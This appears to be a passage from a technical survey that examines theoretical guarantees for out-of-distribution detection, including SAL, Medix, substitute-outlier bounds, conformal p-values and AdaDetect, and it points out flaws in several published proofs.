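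The condition then becomes πg ≥ 1.011√π, or g ≥ 1.011/√π, which is harder to meet when π is small. The outliers' mean gradient must be at least 3.2 away from the ID mean at π = 10%, and at least 10.1 away at π = 1%.

Du and colleagues measured ζ with CIFAR-100 as ID data and photographs of textures as outliers, and concluded that real data easily satisfy the condition:

| Outlier share π | Measured ζ | Required ζ if R\* = 0 | ζ if proportional to π |
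|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 2.49 | 0.71 | 2.09 |
| 100% | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.18 |

The last column gives the values the definition implies for a single classifier with a discrepancy of 4.18 at π = 100%. At π = 5%, the implied value falls just short of the requirement. The measured values lie close to a straight line that would reach about 0.7 at π = 0, where the discrepancy should be zero, possibly because the ID images in the mixture were not in the training data. The classifier is less sure of such images, so their gradients differ from the reference gradient even when there are no outliers.

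The factor of π comes from the proof, not the filter. The proof uses the shift that outliers cause in the mixture's mean gradient, which ID inputs dilute. SAL squares each input's projection before averaging, so the outliers' contribution is diluted only once. Outliers alone add at least πg² to the mixture's average score along the direction from the ID mean to the outlier mean, and the mixture's average score along v is at least as high. If the ID risk is zero and data are unlimited, the outliers' own average score is therefore at least g² at any π, whereas the published argument gives only about πg².

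### An error in the main term

Step 3 of the proof has a more serious problem. It divides the scores by their upper limit M′ but does not divide their average by M′. If μ is the outliers' average score, the correct result with unlimited data is

e_out ≤ (1 − μ/M′) / (1 − T/M′)

The published formula uses A/π, a lower bound on μ, in place of μ/M′. This cannot be right in general, because it makes the guarantee depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10 and every score by 100. If T is also multiplied by 100, the filter keeps the same inputs, but ζ becomes ten times as large, so the condition for a zero main error is much easier to satisfy.

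The published formula holds if M′ is at most 1. But then the average score cannot exceed 1, so A cannot exceed π. The proof that δ(T) is zero requires A to be greater than π, so its condition cannot be met in this case.

With the corrected formula, the main error is zero only if every outlier has the highest possible score, M′. If T is 5% of M′, the filter may miss up to 11% of outliers when their average score is 90% of M′, and up to 53% when it is 50%. M′ reflects the longest gradient that any permitted classifier could have on any input, so real averages are probably much lower than 50% of M′. The filter may still work well at such averages, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

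### The risk of the trained detector

The final theorem concerns the detector trained in step 6. Its risk R(g) is the average loss on ID inputs plus the average loss on outliers. Unlike the total risk, this sum gives outliers the same weight however rare they are. If L is the largest possible loss on one input, then with probability at least 0.89 the trained detector ĝ satisfies

R(ĝ) ≤ min R(g) + 3.5L · δ(T)/(1 − δ(T)) + 9L(1 − π)βR\* / ( π(1 − δ(T))T ) + sampling error

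The minimum is over all detectors the network could represent. The sampling error has one part for each sample. If D also covers the parameters of the detector, and leaving out constants and the dependence on T, these are

- L√D / ( min(π, A) · √n ) for the ID sample;
- L · max(√D, A) / ( min(π, A) · π · √((1 − π)m) ) for the mixture.

If A is at least π, the required size of the mixture grows like 1/π⁴ as outliers become rarer, compared with 1/π² in Blanchard and colleagues' bound.

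These terms are far too large for the bound to be informative about the networks in the experiments. Du and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with about 2.2 million parameters and trained it on 25,000 images. At π = 10%, the first sampling term is about 94L before constants, although the risk can never exceed 2L. Generalisation bounds based on parameter counts usually have this problem for deep networks, so it is not specific to SAL.

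With unlimited data the sampling error disappears, but the two terms with δ(T) and R\* remain. The second term contains (1 − π)/π, the ratio of ID inputs to outliers in the mixture, which is 9 at π = 10% and 99 at π = 1%. When ID inputs outnumber outliers this much, even a small error rate on ID inputs can fill the candidate set with them.

Collecting more specimens does not remove this bias, because the filter makes the same mistakes in every sample. If the classifier confidently mistakes a foreign species for a known one, specimens of the foreign species rarely become candidates, and the detector hardly learns to flag them. The detector also learns to raise false alarms on known species that are hard to classify, because their specimens keep entering the candidate set.

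Training on the whole mixture avoids this bias because it leaves the best ranking unchanged. SAL's filtering introduces some bias but produces a much cleaner set of outliers.

Du and colleagues argue that the bias is small because large networks can reach an ID risk close to zero. A low training loss does not guarantee this, since R\* is an expected loss on new inputs. Their own classifier gets about 26% of new CIFAR-100 images wrong. The best network of the same size might do much better, but nobody knows by how much. The risk cannot exceed 2L, so the first bias term also makes the theorem uninformative unless δ(T) is below about 0.36. With the corrected formula, outliers would have to score at least 64% of the maximum on average.

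### The 2024 experiments

Du and colleagues followed the set-up of the WOODS experiments. They used half of the CIFAR-100 training images to train the classifier and put the other half into the mixture, with π = 10%. There were five outlier datasets, and they tested each separately. The outliers in the mixture and those in the test came from the same dataset, though they were different images. For four of the datasets, 70% of the images were for the mixture and the rest for testing. The FPR95 figures were:

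| Outliers | Best ID-only method on average (ASH) | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 21.36% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 68.37% | 29.58% | 3.53% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 15.27% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-Resize) | 68.18% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Textures | 40.87% | 9.12% | 5.73% |
| Average | 42.81% | 7.80% | 1.88% |

Nearly 90% of SAL's advantage over WOODS came from Places365. On three of the datasets, both methods detected almost every outlier. SAL's classification accuracy was 73.7%, slightly below WOODS's 75.2%.

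Both methods did worse when the outliers resembled the ID data. With 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other 50 as outliers, FPR95 was 29.71% for SAL and 41.28% for WOODS. SAL's miss rate was also higher when the test outliers came from a different dataset than those in the mixture.

The filter itself was much less accurate than the final detector. On the textures data at π = 10%, it kept 3.7% of the ID inputs as candidates and overlooked 30% of the outliers. In a mixture of 10,000, it would find 700 of the 1,000 outliers and add 333 ID inputs to them, so about a third of the candidates would be ID. The next table gives the filter's errors on textures at several outlier shares, and the average FPR95 over all five datasets:

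| Outlier share π | ID inputs kept | Outliers overlooked | ID share of candidates | FPR95, SAL | FPR95, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 37% | 48% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 30% | 32% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 22% | 19% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 20% | 6% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 26% | 1% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

At π = 5%, almost half of the candidates are ID inputs, yet the detector still misses few outliers. The second round of training evidently corrects many of the filter's mistakes. When Du and colleagues used the filtering score as the detector, without step 6, the average FPR95 was 33.58%. The network in step 6 can learn what the correctly identified outliers have in common and use it to recognise those the filter missed, which is easier when all the outliers come from one dataset. The evaluator can also reset the alarm threshold after training when measuring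 FPR95, so ID inputs among the candidates do little harm as long as the ranking stays good.

The theorem does not account for any of this and assumes that each filtering error could cause the maximum loss for the detector. The experiments are good evidence that SAL works when π is at least 5% and future outliers come from the same source, but they do not test the bound.

### What class labels contribute

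SAL needs class labels to train its first classifier, whereas the methods of Blanchard and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do not. Class labels contain no direct information about outliers, but they can change the features that a network learns. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) studies this effect with a graph whose points are ID images and cropped, blurred or otherwise altered copies of them.

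Without class labels, the graph links two points if they could be copies of the same image. Class labels add links between all images of the same class. The leading eigenvectors of the graph's matrix of link strengths provide features for each image. The researchers compare how well a linear classifier can separate ID inputs from outliers using features computed with and without class labels.

They prove a lower bound on the improvement that class labels bring. The bound is largest when outliers resemble ID data, when the ID images are sparsely linked without labels, and when ID images have strong links to other ID classes. For example, a network trained without labels on two breeds of cat may give a third breed almost the same features as those two. Labels that separate the two known breeds can also help set the third apart. A dog looks different enough to be set apart without labels. With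 CIFAR-100 as ID data, class labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for outliers close to the ID data and by 6.06% for distant ones.

The result compares features and does not bound the miss rate of a detector a developer could train. Fitting the linear classifier requires membership labels, which the developer does not have.

### Medix: filtering by medians

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's two stages but uses a different filter. It takes the median of the mixture's gradients separately for each parameter and measures its distance from the mean ID gradient. The ideal filter would search all subsets of the mixture for the one whose median is closest to the ID mean, and treat the remaining inputs as outliers. There are too many subsets to search, so the actual algorithm repeatedly removes the inputs whose individual removal would reduce the distance most, and stops when the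 reduction becomes small.

Their two theorems apply only to the ideal filter, and they assume that it keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs in the mixture. A developer would need to know the outlier share in the sample to run it. With unlimited data, the bounds are

- e_in ≤ π/(1 − π);
- e_out ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) plus a term that shrinks as the gradients of outliers and ID inputs become better separated, for π up to 50%.

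Neither bound is better than chance. A filter that discards the right number of inputs at random discards a fraction π of the ID inputs, which is less than the first bound, π/(1 − π). It keeps a fraction 1 − π of the outliers, which is at most the second bound, (1 − π)/(2π), when π is at most 50%. At π = 10%, the second bound is 4.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. At π = 50%, it is 0.5, the same as the error rate of random selection. There is also no bound on the risk of the trained detector.

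With CIFAR-100 and π = 50%, Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.42%, against 6.74% for WOODS. Abbas and colleagues chose their filter's settings to maximise detection performance, which requires outliers labelled as such. They left SAL out of their comparison tables, but Du and colleagues had earlier reported an average FPR95 of 1.4% for it at the same outlier share and on the same five datasets. The two papers' figures for WOODS match. Medix therefore does not clearly improve on SAL, in theory or on this benchmark.

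### A 2026 guarantee on false alarms

An unlabelled mixture can also be used to set a detector's threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a rule for doing this that limits the false-alarm rate. The rule needs only past inputs from the mixture and an upper bound π_up on the outlier share, and it works for any score function and any outlier distribution.

Suppose the detector flags a fraction F of the mixture. Flagged ID inputs make up a fraction of the mixture equal to 1 − π times the false-alarm rate. This fraction cannot exceed F, so the false-alarm rate is at most F/(1 − π). To keep it below a cap c, the developer chooses a threshold at which F is at most c(1 − π_up). Since the developer sees only a sample, they subtract a margin from this limit using Massart's inequality. The margin is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 inputs at 97.5% confidence.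 The guarantee can fail if the sample is unrepresentative or if π is higher than π_up.

With a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate and an upper bound of 10% on the outlier fraction, the detector may flag at most 4.5% of the mixture. If outliers make up 10% of the mixture, even a perfect score function can catch no more than 45% of them. At π = 1%, the limit is 4.95% of the mixture, which leaves room to flag every outlier. The false-alarm guarantee therefore does little to limit detection when outliers are rare, but it does not ensure that the detector catches any of them.

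## Guarantees from substitute outliers

A developer who has no mixture from deployment can still train a detector on substitute outliers, either randomly generated points or real inputs from another source. Every substitute comes with a membership label, so the usual generalisation bounds apply to the miss rate on substitutes. Extending the guarantee to real outliers requires either an assumption about how they relate to the substitutes or an extra error term for the shift between the two.

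### An artificial mixture

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, proved an early bound for detectors trained without real outliers. They replace the real mixture of ID inputs and outliers with an artificial one, which they call the auxiliary domain. Its ID inputs have the same distribution as the real ones, but its outliers fill the region without ID data.

To build it, the developer generates m points from a chosen distribution U, for example a uniform distribution over a range that contains all the ID data. Let r(x) be the ID density at x divided by the density of U. Each generated point gets a weight:

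- r(x), if r(x) is above zero;
- a constant β, if r(x) is zero.

The first weight makes the generated points match the ID data, and the second makes the remaining points serve as outliers. For an outlier share of π (α in the paper), β must be π/((1 − π)U₀), where U₀ is the probability that a point drawn from U falls in the region without ID data. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and U is uniform between 0 and 4. Then r is 4 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, and U₀ is 0.75. For π = 0.1, every generated point above 1 gets a weight of about 0.148.

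The learner minimises what Fang and colleagues call the auxiliary risk, which is the loss on the labelled ID sample plus a correction for the artificial outliers. To compute the correction, the learner applies the subtraction Le and colleagues use for real mixtures to the weighted generated points and replaces negative values with zero. Here π is known because the developer sets it.

In practice the developer has to estimate r, and an estimate is rarely exactly zero. A generated point therefore counts as an outlier if its estimated ratio is below a cut-off t, with a gradual transition between t and 2t. For a set H with a finite Natarajan dimension and m at least as large as n, the theorem bounds the estimation error, up to constant factors, by

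(max(1, β/t) + β) / n^((1−η)/2) + β · U(0 < r ≤ 2t)

where η can be any small positive number. The first term is the basis for the claim that the error is close to order 1/√n. The second depends on how much of U falls where ID inputs are possible but rare. It does not shrink with n, so the developer has to lower t as the sample grows, and this makes the first term larger. If the ID density tapers off so that U(0 < r ≤ 2t) is proportional to t, the best choice of t gives an error of order n^(−1/4). The faster rate needs an ID density that stops abruptly at its edge, or a user who tolerates a small fixed error.

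The theorem's assumptions also cannot all hold when the measurements are continuous and π is positive. The proof requires r to belong to the function space of a Gaussian kernel. Functions in that space are so smooth that any function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, but r has to be zero throughout the region without ID data. A kernel that allows less smooth functions would remove the conflict, but the rate would probably be slower.

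### When the shift term vanishes

The general bound for the real mixture has a further term, π(D + Λ). With the 0–1 loss, D is the largest difference, over all functions in H, between how often a function disagrees with the trained function h on real outliers and how often it does so on artificial ones. Λ is the lowest sum of the miss rates on real and artificial outliers that any function in H achieves, so it is zero if H contains a function that flags everything. More data does not reduce D or Λ.

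Fang and colleagues remove this term with two assumptions:

- Realisability for unknown classes: H contains a function h₀ that separates ID inputs from outliers perfectly over the whole input space. For every h in H, it also contains the function that flags whatever h₀ flags and otherwise agrees with h.
- Coverage: the artificial mixture gives positive probability to every region where real inputs occur with positive probability.

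By the first assumption, a function in H can eliminate all misses without raising the ID risk, so the best function for the artificial mixture has the lowest possible ID risk and misses no artificial outliers. The region where it wrongly accepts inputs therefore has probability zero under the artificial outliers and, by coverage, under the real ones. This makes the function optimal for the real mixture too.

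This works for the exact optimum, but a finite sample only gets the learner close to it. In the earlier example, a detector that accepts everything up to 1.03 misses 1% of the artificial outliers, which lie between 1 and 4. If the real outliers all lie between 1 and 1.03, it misses all of them, even though both assumptions hold. For any fixed outlier distribution, the miss rate still falls to zero as the sample grows, but the 1/√n rate does not automatically hold.

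A guarantee on the miss rate for artificial outliers carries over to real ones if the real outlier density is nowhere more than B times the artificial one, because the real miss rate is then at most B times the artificial miss rate. B can be very large when the artificial outliers are drawn uniformly. If real outliers fill only the upper half of the range of each of p measurements, B is roughly 2^p, or about 1,000 for ten measurements. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% on real outliers would then require missing no more than about 0.005% of the artificial ones.

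### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

The later impossibility theorems do not contradict this result, because they rely on cases that its assumptions exclude. Perfect separation rules out both overlap between ID data and outliers and an H that is too simple for the domain. The developer fixes the weight π in advance, whereas the 2022 definition mostly requires success for every π. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, all outliers sit at a single unknown point. A continuous U gives that point probability zero, so coverage fails.

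The definitions also differ. Fang and colleagues allow the sample size to depend on the distribution, and they don't require that the user can tell when the sample is large enough. Suppose ID inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for a gap of width w, and all outliers lie in the gap. Uniform artificial points cover the gap, so a learner will eventually find it. But the gap is detectable in the ID sample only when n is well above 1/w, so no single n is enough for every w. In 2021, Fang and colleagues listed what happens without their realisability assumption as an open problem. The 2022 theorems partly solved it by showing that learning then becomes impossible for many choices of H.

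### The algorithm in practice

Fang and colleagues' algorithm, AOSR ("auxiliary open-set risk"), departs from the theory. It generates three random points per training input in a trained classifier's feature space. It scores them with an isolation forest instead of estimating r, because the theorem's estimator takes time quadratic in the number of points. By default, the 10% of generated points scored as most anomalous serve as outliers. A network with K + 1 outputs then trains on both the training inputs and the generated points.

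The first test of the rate used two crescent-shaped clusters, with outliers spread uniformly around them. Accuracy approached 100% at 15,000 training inputs. The error stayed between 0.5/√n and 8/√n, a band wide enough to also fit a constant error of 6% at every sample size tested. The test outliers were uniform, like the substitutes, so the experiment gives little evidence about shift between the two.

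With handwritten digits as ID data, AOSR was evaluated by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the ten digits and the outlier class. It scored 0.953 on images of pure noise, compared with 0.859 for the best earlier method. On handwritten letters it scored 0.825, below the earlier method's 0.850. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the result on letters and worsened it on noise, so the best setting depends on outliers that the developer has not seen. Replacing the isolation forest, which the theorem does not cover, with the estimator from the theorem lowered the average score from 0.910 to 0.855.

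### Substitutes from another dataset

Real inputs from another source look more like real outliers than random points do, but they may leave large gaps. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, illustrate this with blood pressure. Suppose healthy patients have readings between 100 and 130, and the developer has collected readings between 150 and 180 from sick patients. A detector that flags everything above 140 classifies both groups perfectly, but it will miss any later sick patients with readings between 70 and 90. A detector that flags everything below 95 or above 135 would catch them. Both detectors fit the training data equally well, so more data from patients with high blood pressure would not help the developer choose between them.

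Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, turn this observation into a bound. Let f be the true membership label, and let e_train(h, g) and e_test(h, g) be the probabilities that h and g disagree on an input from the training mixture and the test mixture. The training mixture contains substitutes and the test mixture contains real outliers. Let h_aux be a best detector for the training mixture and h_ood a best detector for the test mixture. The proof uses the triangle inequality, e(h, g) ≤ e(h, k) + e(k, g), several times:

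1. The test error e_test(h, f) is at most e_test(h, h_ood) + e_test(h_ood, f). The second part is the lowest error that any detector in H can reach.
2. Moving the first part to the training mixture gives e_train(h, h_ood) plus the integral of |p_test − p_train| · |h − h_ood|, where p_test and p_train are the densities of the mixtures.
3. Inserting h_aux splits the integral. One piece measures how far h is from h_aux, and training can reduce it. The other is at most e_test(h_aux, h_ood) + e_train(h_aux, h_ood).
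4. Standard learning theory bounds e_train(h, f) by the error on the M training inputs plus a complexity term and √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)).

If H contains a perfect detector, the remaining constants are zero, and with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M))

The shift error is the largest value of e_test(h, h_ood) among detectors that are optimal on the training mixture. In the blood-pressure example, the detector with the threshold at 140 is one of these, so the shift error is at least π.

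A flexible H contains a detector that is correct on all ID inputs and in every region the substitutes cover, but accepts everything else. The shift error is therefore π times the fraction of future outliers outside the covered regions. If that fraction is 40%, the bound cannot rule out a miss rate of 40%. More substitutes from the covered regions reduce the sampling error but leave the 40% unchanged. A new kind of substitute lowers it only if it covers some of the remaining outliers, and covering half of them lowers it to 20%.

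In their theorem on diversity, Yao and colleagues prove only that adding new classes of substitutes does not raise the upper bound, and they assume that all substitutes are OOD. The proof allows networks of unlimited depth so that H contains the detectors it needs. Such networks can fit any labelling of a sample, so the bound's complexity term does not shrink as the sample grows, and the bound yields no usable number.

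### Quantity and diversity in experiments

Yao and colleagues tested how the diversity of substitute outliers affects detection. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and small crops of ImageNet photographs as substitutes. The full substitute set had 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. When they kept all the classes but reduced the number of images in steps to 10%, detection remained fairly stable. They then held the number of images at about 128,000 and reduced the classes from 1,000 to 100. Every method they compared became markedly worse, although each remaining class had ten times as many images.

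This agrees with the theory, but fewer classes may also mean fewer images that resemble the test outliers, and the experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of resemblance.

The diverseMix method creates new substitute outliers by blending pairs of existing ones, giving more weight to the image that the network still finds familiar. Its guarantee assumes that blending two outliers of different classes produces something from neither class. The proof also assumes, without justification, that the result is still an outlier. This second assumption can fail. For example, blood-pressure readings of 70 and 160 are both abnormal, but their average, 115, is healthy. The risk is smaller with photographs, because a blend of two rarely looks like a normal picture of anything.

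The next table gives FPR95, averaged over several outlier datasets. The first two columns both use the energy score, first without and then with substitutes in training. In the ImageNet rows, 200 classes are ID and the other 800 supply the substitutes.

| ID data and test outliers | No substitutes | With substitutes | diverseMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six datasets | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
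| CIFAR-100, six datasets | 65.9% | 19.3% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, similar outliers | 70.4% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, distant outliers | 53.9% | 58.1% | 48.6% |

Substitutes help greatly on CIFAR. On ImageNet, they reduce misses among similar outliers by about ten percentage points, but the ordinary method shows no benefit for distant outliers, where the increase from 53.9% to 58.1% is within the variation between runs. Results also vary widely between the datasets being averaged. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, diverseMix missed 0.01% of the outliers in one set of scene photographs and 26.6% in another. The shift error depends on which outliers the detector encounters, so a good average does not bound it.

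### Known outliers plus random points

In the blood-pressure example, random readings across the whole range would have shown that the detector was bad, because some of them would fall between 70 and 90. Lau and colleagues train on ID inputs, known outliers and uniformly random points together, and prove a bound for this combination.

Suppose that there are p measurements, each between 0 and 1, and let ω be the weight of the known outliers. The artificial outlier distribution then has density ω · p_known(x) + (1 − ω). Let g(x) be the probability that x is ID minus the probability that it is OOD, when ID inputs and artificial outliers are mixed in a chosen proportion. Inputs with g(x) near zero are ambiguous, and the theorem uses a standard condition, due to Tsybakov, on how common they are:

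P(|g(x)| ≤ t) ≤ c₀ · t^θ for every t > 0

The condition always holds for θ = 0, and a larger θ means fewer ambiguous inputs. The function g must also be Hölder-continuous with a smoothness exponent γ. If n_min is the size of the smallest of the three samples, the excess risk of a suitable neural network is at most of order

( (log n_min)⁴ / n_min )^( γ(θ+1) / (p + γ(θ+2)) )

The exponent is the best possible in general, but it worsens quickly as p grows. If γ = θ = 1 and we ignore logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes 4 times as much data with one measurement (p = 1), about 90 times as much with ten, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much with 100.

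Within the proof, each source of data has its own sampling error. For a single network fixed in advance, with an outlier share of π in the artificial mixture, these errors are proportional to

- (1 − π)^(1/(θ+2)) / n^((θ+1)/(θ+2)) for ID inputs;
- (πω)^(1/(θ+2)) / m_known^((θ+1)/(θ+2)) for known outliers;
- (π(1 − ω))^(1/(θ+2)) / m_random^((θ+1)/(θ+2)) for random points.

Random points take almost no effort to generate, so the number of known outliers usually limits the guarantee. With 10,000 ID inputs, 50 known outliers, π = ω = 0.5 and θ = 1, the known-outlier term is about 27 times as large as the ID term.

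The theorem has no shift term because it covers only the artificial outliers. It can be extended to future outliers if their density never exceeds B, in which case their miss rate is at most B/(1 − ω) times the miss rate on the artificial outliers. However, some random points land among the ID inputs, where a good detector has to accept them, so even the best detector may have a miss rate well above zero on the artificial outliers.

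Lau and colleagues give a second reason for adding random points. If ID inputs and known outliers occupy adjacent regions, g jumps from 1 to −1 at the boundary, and no continuous function can approximate it closely. Random points smooth out the jump. But the jump hinders this method of proof more than it hinders learning. In their one-dimensional example, a single threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and a learner could find it at the fast realisable rate.

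### The cost of adding random points

In experiments on five collections of data, random points improved the results of an ordinary neural classifier for 19 of 24 types of unknown outlier. With DeepSAD, a method that first learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, they helped for only 9 of the 24. Lau and colleagues also varied the number of random points on a dataset of network attacks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like average precision, reflects the fraction of alarms that are genuine:

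| Random points per real training input | Denial of service (unknown) | Probing (unknown) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.298 |

Without random points, the classifier did worse than chance on both unknown attacks (0.431 and 0.197). Adding one random point per thousand real inputs produced most of the improvement. Detection of the known attack declined steadily as more random points diluted the real examples.

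### A bound that favours poor substitutes

In *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023) generate both outliers and ID inputs from noise. They change a noise image in T small steps until an existing classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. They then train a second network on the images from every step. Its target at step t mixes the classifier's prediction, with weight (t/T)^a, and a uniform distribution over the classes, so early images count as outliers and late ones as ID.

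Zhao and colleagues bound the second network's error on this synthetic mixture, again without a shift term. Part of the bound is proportional to (a + 1)(2a + 1)/a², which falls from 6 at a = 1 towards 2 as a increases, so they conclude that a larger a is better. But as a grows without limit, the classifier's prediction keeps its weight only at the last step. An image one step earlier, which looks almost the same, gets the same target as pure noise. The bound is lowest for this useless choice because it measures only how well the network learns its substitutes, regardless of how they relate to real outliers.

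## Guarantees that do not promise to catch outliers

A bound on the miss rate requires either a sample of the outliers that the detector will face or an assumption about how they relate to the available data. A developer who has neither can still guarantee a limit on false alarms, or on the errors that a classifier makes on the inputs it accepts, whether or not those inputs are outliers.

### Conformal p-values

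Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard way to limit false alarms. The developer trains a score function S on part of the ID data and sets aside n other ID inputs as a calibration sample. If low scores are suspicious, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at most S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most a chosen level α. For example, if 12 of 1,000 calibration inputs score as low as a new insect, its p-value is 13/1001, or about 0.013, so a detector with α = 0.05 flags it.

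To prove this, suppose x is ID and no two scores are equal. Then x and the calibration inputs are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and the developer fixed S without looking at any of them. Every ordering of their scores is therefore equally likely (the draws are exchangeable), so the rank of x is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, so it is at most α with probability ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), which is never more than α. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this probability is 50/1001, or 4.995%.

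This argument does not depend on outliers or on the quality of the score, so developers can use any score. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies the method to specialised language models. It scores an input by how much dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) the model tolerates on that input.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with α = 0.05 cannot raise an alarm if n is less than 19. The guarantee also assumes that the ID data do not drift. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors calibrated on old ID data had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate.

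### The average guarantee and the one for a single calibration sample

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and new inputs. A developer has only one calibration sample, and the false-alarm rate with that sample may be higher or lower than 5%.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the detector flags every input that scores below the 50th-lowest calibration score. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of all ID inputs that score below this threshold. For continuous scores, it has the same distribution as the 50th-smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(50, 951). Its mean is 0.050 and its standard deviation is 0.0069, whatever the outliers are. The false-alarm rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of calibration samples, and above 5% in almost half of them.

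A developer who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% can use the 39th-lowest calibration score as the threshold instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3.9%, but the detector will miss more outliers.

The relative spread of the false-alarm rate is about 1/√(nα). With n = 1,000 calibration inputs, it is 14% at α = 0.05 but 32% at α = 0.01, so stricter levels need larger calibration samples.

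Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are valid for the developer's own calibration sample at every level at once. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Massart's inequality would raise the smallest one to 0.04 by the paper's formula, although its text puts the value above 0.1. The difference matters because only small p-values lead to alarms.

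### Limiting the fraction of alarms that are false

A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high when outliers are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, about one alarm in six was correct. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of alarms that are false, where the fraction counts as zero if there are no alarms.

The usual way to limit the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the m p-values in a batch are at most αk/m, and flags the inputs with those p-values. At a threshold t, one expects at most mt false alarms, which is αk among k alarms when t = αk/m.

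Suppose the detector in the example still catches 80 of the 100 outliers at a much stricter threshold. For an FDR of 10%, the procedure would set the threshold at about 0.0009 and raise about nine false alarms. This requires at least 1,100 calibration inputs, because with fewer, no p-value could be that small.

The original proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration sample. If this sample happens to contain unusually few low scores, all the p-values are too small. This dependence makes some statistical tests fail, including Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers. The test should raise a false alarm for 5% of clean batches, but Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples, it does so for 20.5% if the batch is three times the size of the calibration sample.

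Bates and colleagues also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR. The p-values of ID inputs are positively dependent, but in a way already known not to break the procedure's guarantee, so the FDR is at most (1 − π)α. At π = 50%, this is only half of the permitted level α. Storey's correction estimates the share of ID inputs from the number of large p-values and uses it to raise the FDR most of the way up to α. They prove that the FDR remains at most α with this correction.

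The FDR is an average, so it does not limit the fraction of false alarms in any particular batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives simultaneous upper bounds on that fraction and allows each outlier to come from a different distribution.

### AdaDetect: learning from the batch under test

The score function in Bates and colleagues' method learns from ID data alone, although the batch under test contains the very outliers that the detector should find. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, use this batch to improve the scores. Their method, AdaDetect, has four steps:

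1. Split the ID sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the batch under test, and train a classifier to distinguish this mixture from the training part.
3. Use the classifier's output as the score, and compute each test input's p-value from the calibration scores.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

The p-values remain valid even though the method uses the same inputs for training and testing, which would normally invalidate them. The classifier's training treats calibration and test inputs exactly alike, so swapping an ID test input with a calibration input would not change the classifier, and all orderings of these inputs' scores are still equally likely. The FDR is therefore at most (1 − π)α for any classifier, even a badly overfitted one. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' guarantee on the miss rate requires the developer to keep part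 of the mixture out of training.

As in Blanchard and colleagues' work, the best score is the density ratio of outliers to ID inputs. Adding calibration inputs to the mixture leaves that ranking unchanged but dilutes the outliers. If the calibration part is as large as the batch, the outlier share in the mixture is only π/2. Marandon and colleagues prove that AdaDetect's detection rate falls short of the best achievable one by at most a sampling error divided by this diluted share. Rare outliers are therefore as much of a problem as before, but they reduce only the detection rate, not the false-alarm guarantee.

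In their experiments, 5,000 ID inputs were available, 1,000 of them for calibration. The batch contained 900 ID inputs and 100 outliers, and the target FDR was 10%. The average detection rates over 100 runs were:

| Dataset | Isolation forest trained on ID data only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensors | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit-card fraud | 39% | 85% | 68% |
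| Network attacks | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% | 40% |
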